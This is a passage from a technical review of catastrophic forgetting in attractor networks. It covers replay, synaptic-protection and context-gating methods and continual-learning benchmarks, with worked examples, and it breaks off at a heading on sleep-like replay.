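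Training on damaged copies can keep the basins large. In each round, McCallum flipped 5 percent of a pattern's units and trained the network to restore them. But applying this training to everything the network settled into gave the blends large basins too, so fewer than five real patterns remained stable in a network of 100 units. Rehearsal strong enough to protect basins therefore needs a way to tell real memories from false ones.

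Robins and McCallum proposed such a test in 2004, based on how evenly a state's margins are spread. For a network of 100 units, it calculates

R = (sum of the ten smallest margins) / (sum of the ten largest margins).

In a large Hebbian network storing three unrelated patterns, R is close to 1 for a stored pattern, whose margins are all about equal. R is one third for a blend of the three, whose margins are either 1.5 or 0.5. In practice, crosstalk lowers both values. In one of McCallum's networks of 100 units with five stored patterns, R was 0.50 for a stored pattern and 0.14 for a spurious one.

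McCallum then rehearsed only states with an R above 0.25, using damaged copies. The network first learned five random patterns, then others one at a time, for a total of 100. In 100 repetitions of this experiment, with 2,000 random starts for every new pattern, no spurious state passed the filter. About 25 patterns were stable, and the random starts reached about 18 of them. The table compares this with other methods in the same network.

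| Method | Stable patterns after learning 100, approximately |
|---|---|
| Hebbian learning with decay | 7 |
| Delta rule without rehearsal | slightly more than 7 |
| Pseudorehearsal of all resting states | 15 |
| Pseudorehearsal of states with R above 0.25 | 25 |
| Rehearsal of real memories found from random starts, identified from an outside list | just under 30 |
| Rehearsal of every earlier pattern from an outside list | 90 |

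The last two rows show that when the network has to find its own memories, it keeps only about a third of what complete rehearsal can preserve, even with a perfect test for false memories. This is because it never retrieves many of the real ones.

The filter also works poorly when memories are similar. The letters C and O in McCallum's character set differ at only two units. Each letter pulls those two units in its own direction, so their margins are small and R is low. The filter then rejects real memories, and the network loses them. For good results, according to McCallum, the first set should contain fewer than about 0.3N patterns, and the patterns should be fairly independent.

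The strength of rehearsal determines which memories survive. When McCallum trained as strongly on rehearsed states as on new patterns, most surviving patterns were among the first 30, and newer ones usually disappeared soon after being learned. The newer patterns' basins were too small to be reached from random starts, so the network didn't rehearse them. Halving the learning step and the amount of damage for rehearsed states shifted the survivors towards recent patterns. In this experiment, two networks could store similar numbers of patterns while one protected its oldest memories and the other mostly replaced them, so total storage is a poor guide to whether old memories are safe.

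### Searching for memories the network has not yet visited

Random starts waste many visits on memories the network has already found. Saighi and Rozenberg (2025), in *Autonomous retrieval for continuous learning in associative memory networks*, address the large-basin objection directly by making each visited memory temporarily harder to reach, so that the network moves on to the others.

Their network has graded units. Each unit has an internal potential uᵢ and an activity vᵢ, which rises with the potential from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. During a search, the potentials obey

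c duᵢ/dt = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ − Aᵢvᵢ − uᵢ/r,

where c and r are constants that set how fast the potential changes and leaks away. Aᵢ is the unit's self-inhibition, which starts at zero. Every search begins with all potentials at zero and all activities at one half. After the network has settled, each Aᵢ increases by βvᵢ, where β is a small constant. This inhibits the units that were active in the memory just found. The potentials then return to zero and the search starts again, while the ordinary weights stay the same throughout.

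A little inhibition can send the activity into another basin because the starting state lies close to the boundaries between basins. With β at 0.1, one visit can be enough, though it reduces the initial push on an active unit by only about 0.05, compared with the unit's potential of 6 in a stored memory. Fiebig and Lansner's networks also move between memories because active units become less responsive, but Saighi and Rozenberg wanted a method that works for memories sharing most of their units. They note that some earlier models of spontaneous replay required memories with little overlap.

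Inhibition can also distort the state the network settles into. To remove the distortion, the network can end each search with a free phase, in which it switches off the inhibition and settles again. A threshold then turns each unit's activity into 0 or 1 to give the retrieved pattern.

Once the search has found all the stored patterns, the network adds a new one and trains on the whole set. The learning rule, again an error-correcting one, repeatedly adjusts the weights until the predicted potentials match targets of 6 for active units and −6 for inactive ones. Saighi and Rozenberg say that learning a new pattern alone with this rule would quickly erode the old ones, so the network depends on the search to continue learning.

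They illustrate the effect of load with three networks that store random patterns:

- With five patterns in 60 units, a load of 0.08, the network visited every memory in turn. It then returned to them without producing false ones.
- With five patterns in 30 units, a load of 0.17, some searches first ended in a mixture of memories. The free phase resolved the mixture into a stored pattern.
- With 16 patterns in 60 units, a load of 0.27, the network found some memories but mostly settled into false ones. The free phase no longer helped.

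In their main tests, Saighi and Rozenberg ran 20 simulations for each setting and measured how often a network found every stored pattern before finding a false one. Larger networks could reliably recover more patterns. Smaller values of β made false memories less likely but required more searches. When β was well above 0.1, the network recovered no stored patterns.

Moderate similarity between patterns improved the search. Saighi and Rozenberg created each set of patterns by randomising some of the units in a common parent pattern. Retrieval was best when they randomised about half the units, which gives any two patterns an average overlap of about 0.25. They suggest that the shared features push the activity towards the region where all the memories lie, before inhibition selects one. Very similar patterns were much harder to retrieve, and the network could recover them all only at very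 low loads.

The reported tests each start from a network that has learned all its memories together, and measure a single complete retrieval. They don't follow a network through many rounds of retrieval and learning, where errors could accumulate. If the search misses a memory, the next training round leaves it unprotected. If the search returns a false memory, the network learns it as if it were real. Even if each retrieval succeeds 99 percent of the time, the chance of 100 successes in a row is 37 percent.

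The method also needs a second store to hold the complete list of retrieved patterns while the network trains on them many times. The network generates this list, so nobody has to save the original data, but the store temporarily holds everything the network has learned. Saighi and Rozenberg also report that training takes many more rounds than earlier methods for two-state networks, partly because they found that retrieval works better after very precise training.

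### Idle activity without a second task

Spisak and Friston's network has units that are always noisy and weights that can keep changing. Without input, its activity wanders among its attractors while it continues to learn, so it has no separate phase for collecting memories. Spisak and Friston expected these visits to reinforce the attractors and prevent the network from fully forgetting them.

Spisak and Friston tested this on one of the networks they had trained on ten handwritten digits. They ran it for another 50,000 steps, as many as during training, with learning on and no input. Afterwards, it could still restore noisy versions of the ten digits about as well as before, and it did similarly well on digits it had never seen. The attractors had changed somewhat. Some were apparently no longer true minima of the energy but still influenced the noisy activity. They call these "soft attractors".

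The published code, *Simulation 4*, gives a correlation of 0.97 between the weights before and after the idle period. If the changes were random, the error in each weight would be about a quarter of the spread of the weights. The code also raises the precision from 0.17 during training to 1 during the idle period, which should keep the activity closer to the attractors. The paper does not mention this change. The code sets the idle learning rate to 0.001 and labels this as the training value, but the paper gives 0.01 for training. If the paper is right, the network learned ten times more slowly when idle than during training, which would also have limited any drift.

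The experiment tested whether memories drift when a network is idle with learning switched on. The result is useful because self-generated activity could in principle have damaged the memories. Spisak and Friston present it as resistance to catastrophic forgetting, but the network never learned a second task, so the experiment did not test sequential forgetting.

The learning rule also suggests that the visits may not have reinforced anything, because it changes the weights only in response to the gap between a unit's actual activity and the average that the network predicts. Without input, the activity varies randomly around that average, so the weight changes cancel on average as long as the same precision governs activity and learning. The weights still make small random movements, but they have no tendency to return to their earlier values.

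The four-unit network can repair itself because its thresholds leave a gap between the fourth unit's value and its input. Spisak and Friston's network has no such gap on average, so idle activity should preserve its current weights, whether they are intact or a new task has already damaged them. A fair test would alternate new tasks with idle periods and compare the result with a network whose learning was switched off during the idle periods.

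Spisak and Friston acknowledge that their demonstrations use stationary or slowly varying input. They call how the network would perform if its input changed faster than it could learn "an open question". A sudden switch to a new task is an extreme case of such a change.

### Replay during simulated sleep

In *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, González, Sokolov and colleagues (2020) tested this view in a model of the sleeping brain where memories actually interfere with each other. They simulated neurons in the cortex and the thalamus, a deeper structure that helps produce sleep rhythms. The neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. The cortical neurons fire irregularly during simulated waking, and during deep sleep the whole cortex alternates slowly between active and silent periods.

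Each memory is a sequence in which groups of neurons become active in order, for example A, then B, then C. To test recall, González and colleagues stimulated only the first group and measured how well the network completed the rest. A connection between excitatory cortical neurons grew stronger when the sending neuron fired shortly before the receiving one, and weaker when it fired shortly after. Learning a sequence in one direction therefore weakens the connections that would carry it in the opposite direction.

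González and colleagues first trained two sequences in separate parts of the cortex. For each sequence, they stimulated five groups of ten neurons one after another, at intervals of 5 milliseconds. Training the second sequence did not disturb the first. After sleep without any stimulation, the network completed both sequences better than before. During the active periods of sleep, pairs of neurons spontaneously fired in the order they had learned. The connection between two neurons strengthened more if they replayed this order in more of the active periods, and weakened if they did so in fewer than half.

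González and colleagues then trained the network on two sequences that ran in opposite directions through the same neurons. Learning the second sequence damaged the first and could eventually erase it. If the network slept before the first was completely erased, it replayed both sequences and afterwards recalled both better. They also compared sleep with continued training that alternated between the two sequences. Sleep worked as well or better, although the network received no training data while it slept.

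The result is partial evidence against the idea that the stronger memory will take over. The two sequences competed for the same neurons, but replay strengthened a separate set of connections for each, so neither replaced the other. The timing rule may have helped, because González and colleagues balanced strengthening and weakening during sleep, so replay did not strengthen every active connection. However, the main test involved only two memories, and a network with many could replay them much less evenly.

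The memories in this model are also sequences rather than resting states, so it supports the value of replay more directly than that of settling into attractors. But it has the same time limit as the four-unit network, since sleep could rescue the old sequence only while enough of it remained for the network to replay.

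## The view that memories survive when they use different synapses

Replay repairs old memories after new learning has damaged them. The damage would not occur if new learning changed only the connections that old memories do not need. Some researchers try to do this by making important connections harder to change, storing memories in separate units, or tying each memory to a context. Others copy features of real neurons, such as the growth of new synapses and the branches that carry them.

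### Slowing change at important connections

Deistler, Sorbaro and colleagues (2018), in *Local learning rules to attenuate forgetting in neural networks*, studied a Hopfield network whose units are either active (1) or inactive (0), with a fraction f of them active in each pattern. Writing xᵢ for pᵢ − f, the network learns a new pattern in small steps:

change in wᵢⱼ = η (xᵢxⱼ − wᵢⱼ),

where η is the learning rate. The second term makes every weight decay, and a smaller η slows this forgetting only by slowing the learning too. Deistler and colleagues therefore gave each connection its own learning rate, which is lower if the old memories depend more on that connection.

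They measured this dependence by the Fisher information. If the units were slightly noisy, each state of the network would have a certain probability, and the Fisher information indicates how sensitive these probabilities are to a small change in one weight. It equals the variance of xᵢxⱼ over the stored patterns, so calculating it directly would require the old patterns. But when few units are active in each pattern, it is approximately

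wᵢⱼ(1 − wᵢⱼ) − 4f wᵢⱼ,

which depends only on f and the weight itself. With f at 0.1, this rises with the weight up to 0.3, and once the network has stored several patterns, nearly all weights lie below that value. The strong connections are then the important ones.

Sparse patterns have this property because each relies on few connections. If 10 of 100 units are active, only 45 of the 4,950 connections join two active units. The product xᵢxⱼ is 0.81 for those 45 and −0.09 or 0.01 for the rest. When half the units are active, the Fisher information is instead 1/16 − wᵢⱼ², which is greatest for weights of zero, so protecting strong weights would protect the wrong ones.

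Deistler and colleagues tried a hard threshold, above which a weight stops changing, and an exponential rule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly as the weight grows. They also tried a version of the exponential rule that ignores small weight changes. In their first test, a network of 100 units had stored 20 patterns and learned one more. Without protection, learning the new pattern quickly erased all 20. The protected rules preserved them but learned the new pattern more slowly. Two units that are active together in one of 20 patterns have a weight of about 0.03, which changes more than 700 times more slowly than a weight of zero under the exponential setting used in this test.

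In a second, longer test, the network learned 20 initial patterns that Deistler and colleagues did not track, then 80 more one after another. With the hard threshold, it retained new patterns up to the theoretical capacity of about 60, then lost them all at once. With the exponential rule, it forgot gradually and always retained a fixed number of patterns, like a palimpsest network. The exponential rule reached full capacity again when it ignored small changes.

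The hard threshold fails when free connections become scarce. After the network has learned 20 initial patterns and 60 more, about half of its connections have joined two active units in at least one pattern. A new pattern needs 45 specific connections, and on average older patterns already use about half of them.

The comparison overstates the benefit, because the unprotected rule includes decay. Hebbian storage without decay also preserves old patterns until the network reaches capacity. Deistler and colleagues also chose their settings to maximise recall at 60 patterns, but when a network keeps learning, the number of patterns is not known in advance. They acknowledge that slower change only delays overwriting. Elastic weight consolidation, a related method for deep networks, instead adds a penalty for moving important weights away from their old values.

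### Several memory units for each pattern

A dense associative memory, or modern Hopfield network, can store each pattern in its own memory unit. The weights between that unit and the ordinary units encode the pattern. A cue activates the memory unit that matches it best, which then restores the whole pattern. Writing a new pattern into a free memory unit doesn't change the old weights, but a long enough sequence of patterns uses up the free units.

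*Sequential Learning and Retrieval in a Sparse Distributed Memory* (2023) compares this arrangement with a K-winner network, which spreads each memory over several units. Both networks have the same number of weights and learn a pattern by changing the memory units that match it best. After a long sequence of patterns, the K-winner network recalled the newest memories slightly less accurately but retained older ones better. This held for structured patterns as well as random ones.

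A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose a network has 100 memory units with one pattern in each, and every new pattern overwrites a unit at random. After 100 new patterns, an old memory has a 37 percent chance of surviving. Now suppose the network has 1,000 memory units with a tenth as many connections each, and every pattern uses ten of them. After 100 new patterns, an old memory still has 37 percent of its units on average. If any two of its ten units are enough for recall, it has a 93 percent chance of surviving.

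In both cases the new patterns overwrite the same share of the weights. Spreading a memory out helps because the network can recall it from what remains, much as a Hopfield network completes a damaged cue. However, the calculation underestimates forgetting because the K-winner network chooses units by how well they match the input. Similar memories therefore tend to use the same units, and the older memory can lose its units much faster than it would if overwriting were random.

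### A separate context for each memory

Adding a context to each input can remove the overlap that caused interference when the linear unit learned A = (1, 0) and then B = (1, 1). Suppose a third entry represents the context, 1 for A and −1 for B. The inputs are now (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −1), and their overlap is 1 − 1 = 0. The weights start at (1, 0, 0), which gives the correct answer of 1 for A. Training on B until the unit's answer to B reaches 0 changes the weights to (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). The answer to A is then 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, as before.

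Kurikawa and Kaneko (2013), in *Embedding Responses in Spontaneous Neural Activity Shaped through Sequential Learning*, applied a similar idea to a network with loops. In an ordinary Hopfield network, the cue only sets the starting state, and all memories are attractors of the same dynamics. In their network, the cue stays on as an input to every unit and changes which states are attractors, so a target only has to be an attractor while its own input is present. They argue that a new target therefore need not destroy the attractors for earlier targets. They call this view "memories as bifurcations" because a strong enough input causes a bifurcation without changing the weights.

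The network learns one pair of input and target at a time. While the input is on, each weight changes in proportion to

(targetᵢ − xᵢ) xⱼ,

where x is now the activity of a unit, between −1 and 1. This has the same form as the local residual rule, with the target in place of the new pattern. Learning stops when the activity reaches the target, and the next pair follows.

Kurikawa and Kaneko trained networks on 40 random pairs and tested them on the most recent 30. With an input strength of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, the networks could recall about the last 20, or 0.2 pairs per unit. This capacity grew in proportion to network size. Without input, the activity was chaotic but repeatedly came close to the learned targets.

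The 0.2 figure is higher than the Hebbian limit of 0.138, but it was measured with a much weaker standard of recall. Kurikawa and Kaneko counted a target as recalled if the activity resembled it more than it resembled any other pattern, including the input. In their example, the activity settled on the most recent target. For the fifth most recent, it remained chaotic and only resembled the target, and for the 20th, it resembled the target barely more than the input. The network is therefore still a palimpsest, though its memories fade slowly.

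The method also depends on strong input and slow learning. When Kurikawa and Kaneko set the input strength to 1 and the learning rate to 0.5, only the latest target and its mirror image were attractors, whatever the input. With these settings, the activity reaches the target before it has responded much to the input, so the weights mainly record the target, as in a Hopfield network with one memory. With strong input and slow learning, the activity first moves towards the input pattern, so the weights also link that input to its target.

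All the pairs still share one set of weights, so the separation is only partial. Strong, unrelated inputs reduce interference by making the sending units' activities differ between pairs. Since Kurikawa and Kaneko used random inputs and targets, their results do not show how well the network could separate similar inputs.

Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence Transformer*, store new memories in a separate set of weights. Their Hopfield network has 64 oscillators, and a pattern specifies which of them move in step and which are half a cycle apart. One set of Hebbian weights stores the letters K, U and R. A second set stores A, M, O and T and acts on a running average of each oscillator's past states, which they call attention. The old weights have strength 1 − α and the new ones have strength α.

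The abstract describes the outcome as continual learning "without catastrophic forgetting". But Zhou and colleagues also report that the network gradually forgets K, U and R as α increases, while the new letters become stable. The reason is simple. Once the network is at rest, the running average equals the current state, so each oscillator receives the same input as it would from a single set of weights,

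(1 − α) × old weights + α × new weights.

With α at 0.5, the combined weights are the plain Hebbian sum of all seven letters at half strength. The old weights remain intact, so returning α to zero would bring back K, U and R. The method therefore lets someone switch between two sets of memories, but it doesn't show that the first set stays equally accessible when the second is added.

### New synapses in place of unused ones

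The models so far change the strength of existing connections. In the brain, synapses also appear and disappear. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* (Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues, 2014) modelled this process in networks where only a small share of the possible connections exists at any time.

In this model, each place where two neurons come close enough to connect is a potential synapse. It can be empty, hold a silent synapse that has no effect yet, or hold a consolidated synapse that is part of a memory. When two neurons are active together, a silent synapse between them can become consolidated. Consolidated synapses remain, but silent synapses that no memory uses disappear and new ones grow at random places, so the total number stays about the same.

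Knoblauch and colleagues measure the result by effectual connectivity, the fraction of a memory's required connections that exist. For example, if one in ten possible connections exists, a memory that requires 1,000 connections has about 100 at first. If every silent synapse moves to a random place at each step, about a tenth of the missing connections appear each time. After five steps, the memory has about 470.

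Knoblauch and colleagues simulated forgetting by teaching a network 25 blocks of memories one after another. A separate store, modelled on the hippocampus, replayed each block for five time steps while the network learned it. They then tested recall from noisy cues. Networks with fixed connections forgot catastrophically, while networks that could replace synapses did not. This replay only needs to cover the block the network is currently learning, unlike the replay that protects old memories.

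This is stronger evidence about capacity than about sequential forgetting. In Knoblauch and colleagues' basic memory model, learning only strengthens synapses, so the order of training makes no difference and any loss is a form of overload. A network with fixed connections can use only those that happen to be in the right places, which leaves each memory with a weak trace. Moving the unused synapses strengthens the trace without adding more. Recall in this model also takes a single step, so the network does not need to settle into an attractor.

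The model also reproduces two facts about human memory. When Knoblauch and colleagues disabled half of the neurons in one group, older memories survived better than recent ones, as they often do after brain damage. Four separate sessions of five steps also produced better recall than 20 steps in a row. Synapses keep moving between sessions, which probably gives each new session more useful connections to consolidate.

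### Dendrites that learn in different contexts

A real neuron receives most of its input on dendrites, the branches that extend from its cell body. If different memories used different branches, a neuron could take part in several memories without reusing synapses. *Place Cells, Grid Cells, Attractors, and Remapping* proposed a version of this in 2011 for a network that forms new attractors. Synapses on a branch would change only when the branch received context signals and feedback from the rest of the network at the same time.

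Onasch, Miehl and colleagues developed the idea into a detailed simulation in *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity* (*Neuron*, 2026). Each memory in the simulation is an assembly, a group of strongly connected neurons that become active together. Like an attractor memory, an assembly can be recovered from partial input.

Each simulated neuron has several branches, and the voltage in a branch determines how its synapses change. According to Miehl's (2025) summary of the work, the balance between excitation and inhibition on a branch sets the direction and size of the change. Separate groups of inhibitory neurons represent different contexts. Switching to a context releases certain branches from inhibition, so their synapses can change, while inhibition protects the synapses on the other branches. In a network of 400 such neurons, this produced stable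 assemblies on the released branches.

*How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary by the Munich research cluster SyNergy, reports on a model in which assemblies could share neurons without new learning erasing earlier connections. The model could also link assemblies in different brain areas. In one task, it combined images with sounds to tell apart stimuli too similar to distinguish by sight alone.

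This remains a model, and no experiment has yet confirmed that brains protect memories this way. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) acknowledges this and calls the mechanism realistic, although its headline is more confident.

Experiments do support some of its assumptions:

- Mesa (2026), in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*, describes recordings from the hippocampus in which dendrites acted independently of the rest of the neuron.
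- *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity during associative learning* (2022) found that when mice learned to fear a stimulus, dendrites and cell bodies changed differently, and that inhibition specific to each part regulated these changes.
- Cichon and Gan found in 2015 that learning different movements strengthened synapses on different dendrites in living animals. *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing* cites this as evidence that dendrites reduce interference.

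The third finding comes closest to the proposed separation, but it does not show that context signals select the branches. A direct test would require removing the inhibition from protected branches while an animal learned something new, then checking whether the animal lost the older memory.

### The costs of keeping memories apart

Storing memories on separate synapses uses up capacity. Suppose each neuron has ten branches and every context opens one of them. If no two contexts may share a branch, the neuron has none left after ten contexts. If each context instead opens a random branch in each neuron, a new context reopens the branch used by a given earlier context in a tenth of the neurons. After ten new contexts, that branch has been reopened at least once in about 65 percent of the neurons.

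Dividing a fixed number of synapses among the branches also leaves fewer for each context. In sparsely connected attractor networks, capacity is proportional to the number of connections per unit, so a context with a tenth of the synapses can hold only about a tenth as many memories. A context that needs more capacity can't use another's synapses without losing the protection that separate synapses provide. Moving unused synapses to better places, as in Knoblauch and colleagues' model, wastes fewer of them, but the total number of synapses still limits how much the network can store.

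Another objection is that related memories should be able to help each other. Suppose the linear unit starts with all weights at zero and learns to output 1 for B. Without a context entry, its output for A rises from 0 to 0.5, which is useful if A should also produce 1. With opposite contexts for A and B, the output for A stays at 0, so the context that prevents interference also prevents helpful generalisation.

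Partial separation is a possible compromise. *Avoiding Catastrophe* describes a network without attractors in which a context signal selects a small group of neurons for each task, and the groups may overlap. The overlap lets the network reuse some of what it has learned, but tasks can also interfere with each other through the shared neurons. The best amount of overlap depends on how related the tasks are, which may be unknown when the network starts to learn a new one.

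Experiments in mice suggest that brains face a similar compromise. Marcos (2026), in *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability*, changed inhibition in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. More inhibition made memories more stable, but the mice could no longer distinguish similar experiences. Less inhibition while the mice learned overlapping experiences helped them tell those experiences apart, but made the memories more vulnerable to interference, especially when there were many of them. These experiments changed inhibition across a whole region, so they do not test control of single branches.

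The hardest practical problem may be knowing which context applies. In the three-weight example, the unit gives the right answers only if it receives the right context:

| Context entry | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 |
| Missing (set to 0) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Wrong | 0.33 | 0.67 |

When the context is wrong, the old memory is still in the weights, but the unit cannot retrieve it. In a test, this failure would look like forgetting. Protecting synapses during learning also does not ensure that the network recalls the right memory. *Dendritic excitatory-inhibitory balance and branch-specific gating enable selective recall of associative memories* therefore controls individual branches to select which memories a network can recall.

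In several of these models, the researchers supply the context. Zhou and colleagues set α, and Onasch and colleagues assign contexts to groups of inhibitory neurons. A system without this help would have to infer the context from its surroundings, and would be most likely to get it wrong when two situations look alike, which is also when interference is greatest.

Deistler and colleagues' method, the K-winner network, and Knoblauch and colleagues' method need no context signal. They select connections based on connection strength, how well a unit matches the pattern, or which neurons are active together. But if the same cue should lead to different memories on different occasions, none of these methods can determine which one the network should recall.

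## Do attractor networks keep old tasks when trained on new ones?

Most of the experiments so far stored random patterns or a handful of images, which makes it hard to compare attractor networks with other kinds. Standard benchmarks allow a more direct comparison. On these, most attractor networks trained on one task after another without protection lose nearly everything from the earlier tasks, which suggests that attractors are not enough to protect old memories. Replay preserves much of what would otherwise be lost, and some attractor networks can generate the replay material themselves.

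### The benchmarks and how to read their scores

Most of the tests use MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Split MNIST divides the digits into five tasks, so the network first learns to recognise 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. Split CIFAR-10 works the same way with ten kinds of colour photograph, such as cats and ships. Permuted MNIST includes all ten digits in every task, but each task shuffles the pixels in its own fixed way. People can't read the shuffled digits, but a network that ignores which pixels are neighbours can learn them as easily as the originals.

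Split MNIST has an easier and a harder version. In the easier one, as *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* explains, the network is told which task each test image comes from, so it only has to choose between two digits. In the harder one, it must choose among all ten, although it was never trained on digits from different tasks together. *Three types of incremental learning* (Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) calls these task-incremental and class-incremental learning. In *Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* (2026), a review with its own benchmark, the same network scored 97.4 percent on the easier version and 86.8 percent on the harder one.

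The usual score is average accuracy, which is the accuracy on every task, measured after the last one and then averaged. Suppose a network learns three tasks, with these results in percent:

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 98 | | |
| Task 2 | 60 | 96 | |
| Task 3 | 40 | 50 | 94 |

Its average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (40 + 50 + 94)/3, or 61 percent. *Generative Replay for Equilibrium Propagation* (Cook, Sassatelli and colleagues, 2026) also defines learning accuracy, the mean of the diagonal, which is (98 + 96 + 94)/3, or 96 percent. It measures how well the network learned each task when it was trained on that task.

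An average accuracy of about 20 percent on class-incremental Split MNIST means the network has forgotten every task but the last. A network that is perfect on the last task and always wrong on the other four averages (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 100)/5 = 20 percent. Total forgetting gives a higher average on permuted MNIST, because all the tasks use the same ten answers and a network that has forgotten a task still guesses right about one time in ten. With 90 percent on the last of five tasks and 10 percent on the others, it averages 26 percent.

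Average accuracy can also hide a failure to learn. A network that learns the first three of five tasks perfectly and then nothing more would score 60 percent without forgetting anything. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that an agent that learns from rewards can appear stable because it has stopped updating.

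### Equilibrium propagation

Hebbian learning stores patterns, but it is a poor way to train a network to classify images. Equilibrium propagation, which Scellier and Bengio introduced in 2017, trains a settling network to give the right answers. The network has input units, output units and usually a hidden layer between them, and it learns from each example in three steps:

1. Hold the input units at the values of the image and let all the others settle. This is the free phase.
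2. Keep the image in place, pull the output units slightly towards the right answer, and let the network settle again. This is the nudged phase.
3. Change each weight in proportion to the difference between the two resting states,

(sᵢ′sⱼ′ − sᵢsⱼ) / β,

where s is a unit's activity in the free phase, s′ is its activity in the nudged phase, and β is the strength of the nudge. Each connection needs only the activities of its own two units. That makes the rule attractive for low-power analogue circuits, which can settle physically instead of calculating each step.

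The linear unit shows what to expect when such a network learns tasks in sequence. With weights of (1, 0), it outputs 1 for A = (1, 0) and must now learn to output 0 for B = (1, 1). Suppose β is 0.1 and the unit's activity in the free phase settles at its total input, which is 1 for B. The nudge lowers the activity to 1/1.1, or about 0.91. This change divided by β is about −0.91, so the weight change is proportional to −0.91 × B. Gradient descent would give −1 × B, which has the same direction, so after enough steps the weights again end at (0.5, −0.5) and the output for A again falls to 0.5.

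With hidden units, equilibrium propagation still approximates gradient descent on the output error, and the approximation improves as the nudge gets weaker. If it makes nearly the same weight changes as backpropagation, it should cause nearly the same forgetting.

### Replay from a frozen copy

Cook and colleagues tested this on class-incremental Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10. The outcome was uncertain because Li and colleagues had reported in 2022 that some energy-based models forget much less than ordinary classifiers. Cook and colleagues used Hopfield-type networks with 125 hidden units for the digits and 512 for the photographs. Instead of the photographs themselves, the second network received features, which are lists of numbers that a separate, already trained image network extracts from each photograph.

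The fine-tuning baseline's accuracy on each task fell to zero as soon as training on the next one began, partly because every output unit stays in use throughout. While the network learns 2 and 3, the correct value for the "0" output is zero on every image, so the network learns to switch that output off. How much this affects the output for images of 0 depends on their overlap with the new images, as with the linear unit. Suppose such a unit starts with weights of zero and learns to output 1 for an image A. Training it to output 0 for a new image of the same length then lowers its output for A by m², where m is the overlap as a fraction of its maximum. After a single new image, the output for A drops from 1 to 0.51 if m is 0.7, but only to 0.99 if m is 0.1.

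To protect the old tasks, Cook and colleagues froze a copy of the network before each new task. They set all the copy's units, including the input units, to a random state and let them relax with some noise. Afterward, the input units held a made-up image and the output units held its label. The main network trained on these pairs together with the new examples, using up to four made-up examples for each new one. This is pseudorehearsal, which Robins and McCallum applied to Hopfield networks, except that here it produces labelled examples for a classifier.

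At first the made-up images were useless. A network trained by ordinary equilibrium propagation settled into a vague blob in the middle of the image. The input units had always been fixed during training, and only the output units contributed to the error, so nothing had taught the network what its inputs should look like. One input unit x and one output unit y are enough to show the problem. Let their energy be

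E = ½x² + ½y² − wxy,

and suppose the network has learned to answer 0.5 when x is 1, which makes w equal to 0.5. With x held at 1, y settles at 0.5 as it should. Once x is free, however, it receives an input of only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is too little to keep it at 1. It falls, y falls with it, and both end at zero. The network gives the right answer to its input, yet the pair (1, 0.5) is not an attractor.

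Cook and colleagues therefore released 10 percent of the input units during training and pulled those towards their true values in the nudged phase as well. The mean squared error when a trained network filled in missing inputs fell from 5.5 to 0.15 for the digits and from 6.3 to 3.8 for the photograph features. But classification accuracy with all the data available at once also fell, from 92.5 to 86.2 percent on MNIST and from 83.5 to 77.5 percent on CIFAR-10.

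The new images still rarely looked like digits, but they worked as replay material. The table gives average accuracy after all five tasks.

| Training method | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline | 19.4% | 21.9% |
| Replay from a separate generator | 74.8% | 50.5% |
| Self-generated replay | 75.3% | 56.1% |
| Replay of stored examples | 85.6% | 76.6% |
| All tasks together, with input reconstruction | 85.5% | 75.9% |
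| All tasks together | 91.7% | 82.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives 64 percent for self-generated replay on Split CIFAR-10, but its detailed results give 56.1.)

Self-generated replay requires input reconstruction, so its realistic ceiling is the row with reconstruction, not the last row. It closed about 85 percent of the gap between the fine-tuning baseline and that ceiling on the digits, and about 63 percent on the photographs. This is a large gain for a method that stores no data and needs no second model, though the frozen copy temporarily doubles the number of weights.

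Storing examples worked better, and it took no more than 128 images for the digits and 512 sets of features for the photographs. Cook and colleagues defend their own method on hardware grounds, because a small analogue chip may not have enough memory to store examples.

With all the replay methods, accuracy on the first task also stayed high while the network learned later tasks less well. This effect was strongest with self-generated replay. Some of the shortfall in accuracy therefore comes from failing to learn later tasks, not from forgetting. McCallum saw something similar in a Hopfield network, where strong rehearsal protected the earliest patterns at the expense of newer ones.

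Better replay material would probably raise the score. *Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* tested a network whose activity also settles by descending an energy, but trained a separate generator for each digit. Average accuracy on Split MNIST rose from 19.3 percent without replay to 75.2 percent with 250 generated images per digit and 88.5 percent with 2,000. With very simple generators, it rose from 76.1 to 88.1 percent as the number of directions in which the images could vary grew from one to 64. The quality and quantity of the replayed images seem to limit accuracy here more than the network that learns from them does.

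### A high score without protection

One of Cook and colleagues' baselines seems to contradict all this. On ImageNet10, which has ten kinds of photograph split into five tasks, fine-tuning alone reached 72.6 percent, and adding self-generated replay raised that only to 77.4 percent.

The features explain most of this result. Cook and colleagues took them from ResNet-152, an image network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, the much larger collection from which the ten classes come. ResNet-152 had therefore done the hard part before the experiment began, by learning to tell these classes apart while training on all of them together. Only the last step was learned sequentially. If the features of a goldfish and a hen hardly overlap, m is small, and learning about hens barely affects the output for goldfish.

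On Split CIFAR-10, the choice of features changed the score of self-generated replay by 27 points, from 56.1 percent with features from a network trained on ImageNet to 83.4 percent with features from a network trained on CIFAR-10 itself. That difference is larger than most differences between methods, so a high score on pre-trained features is weak evidence that an attractor network resists forgetting. Such a score has to be compared with a fine-tuning baseline that uses the same features.

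### Sleep-like replay

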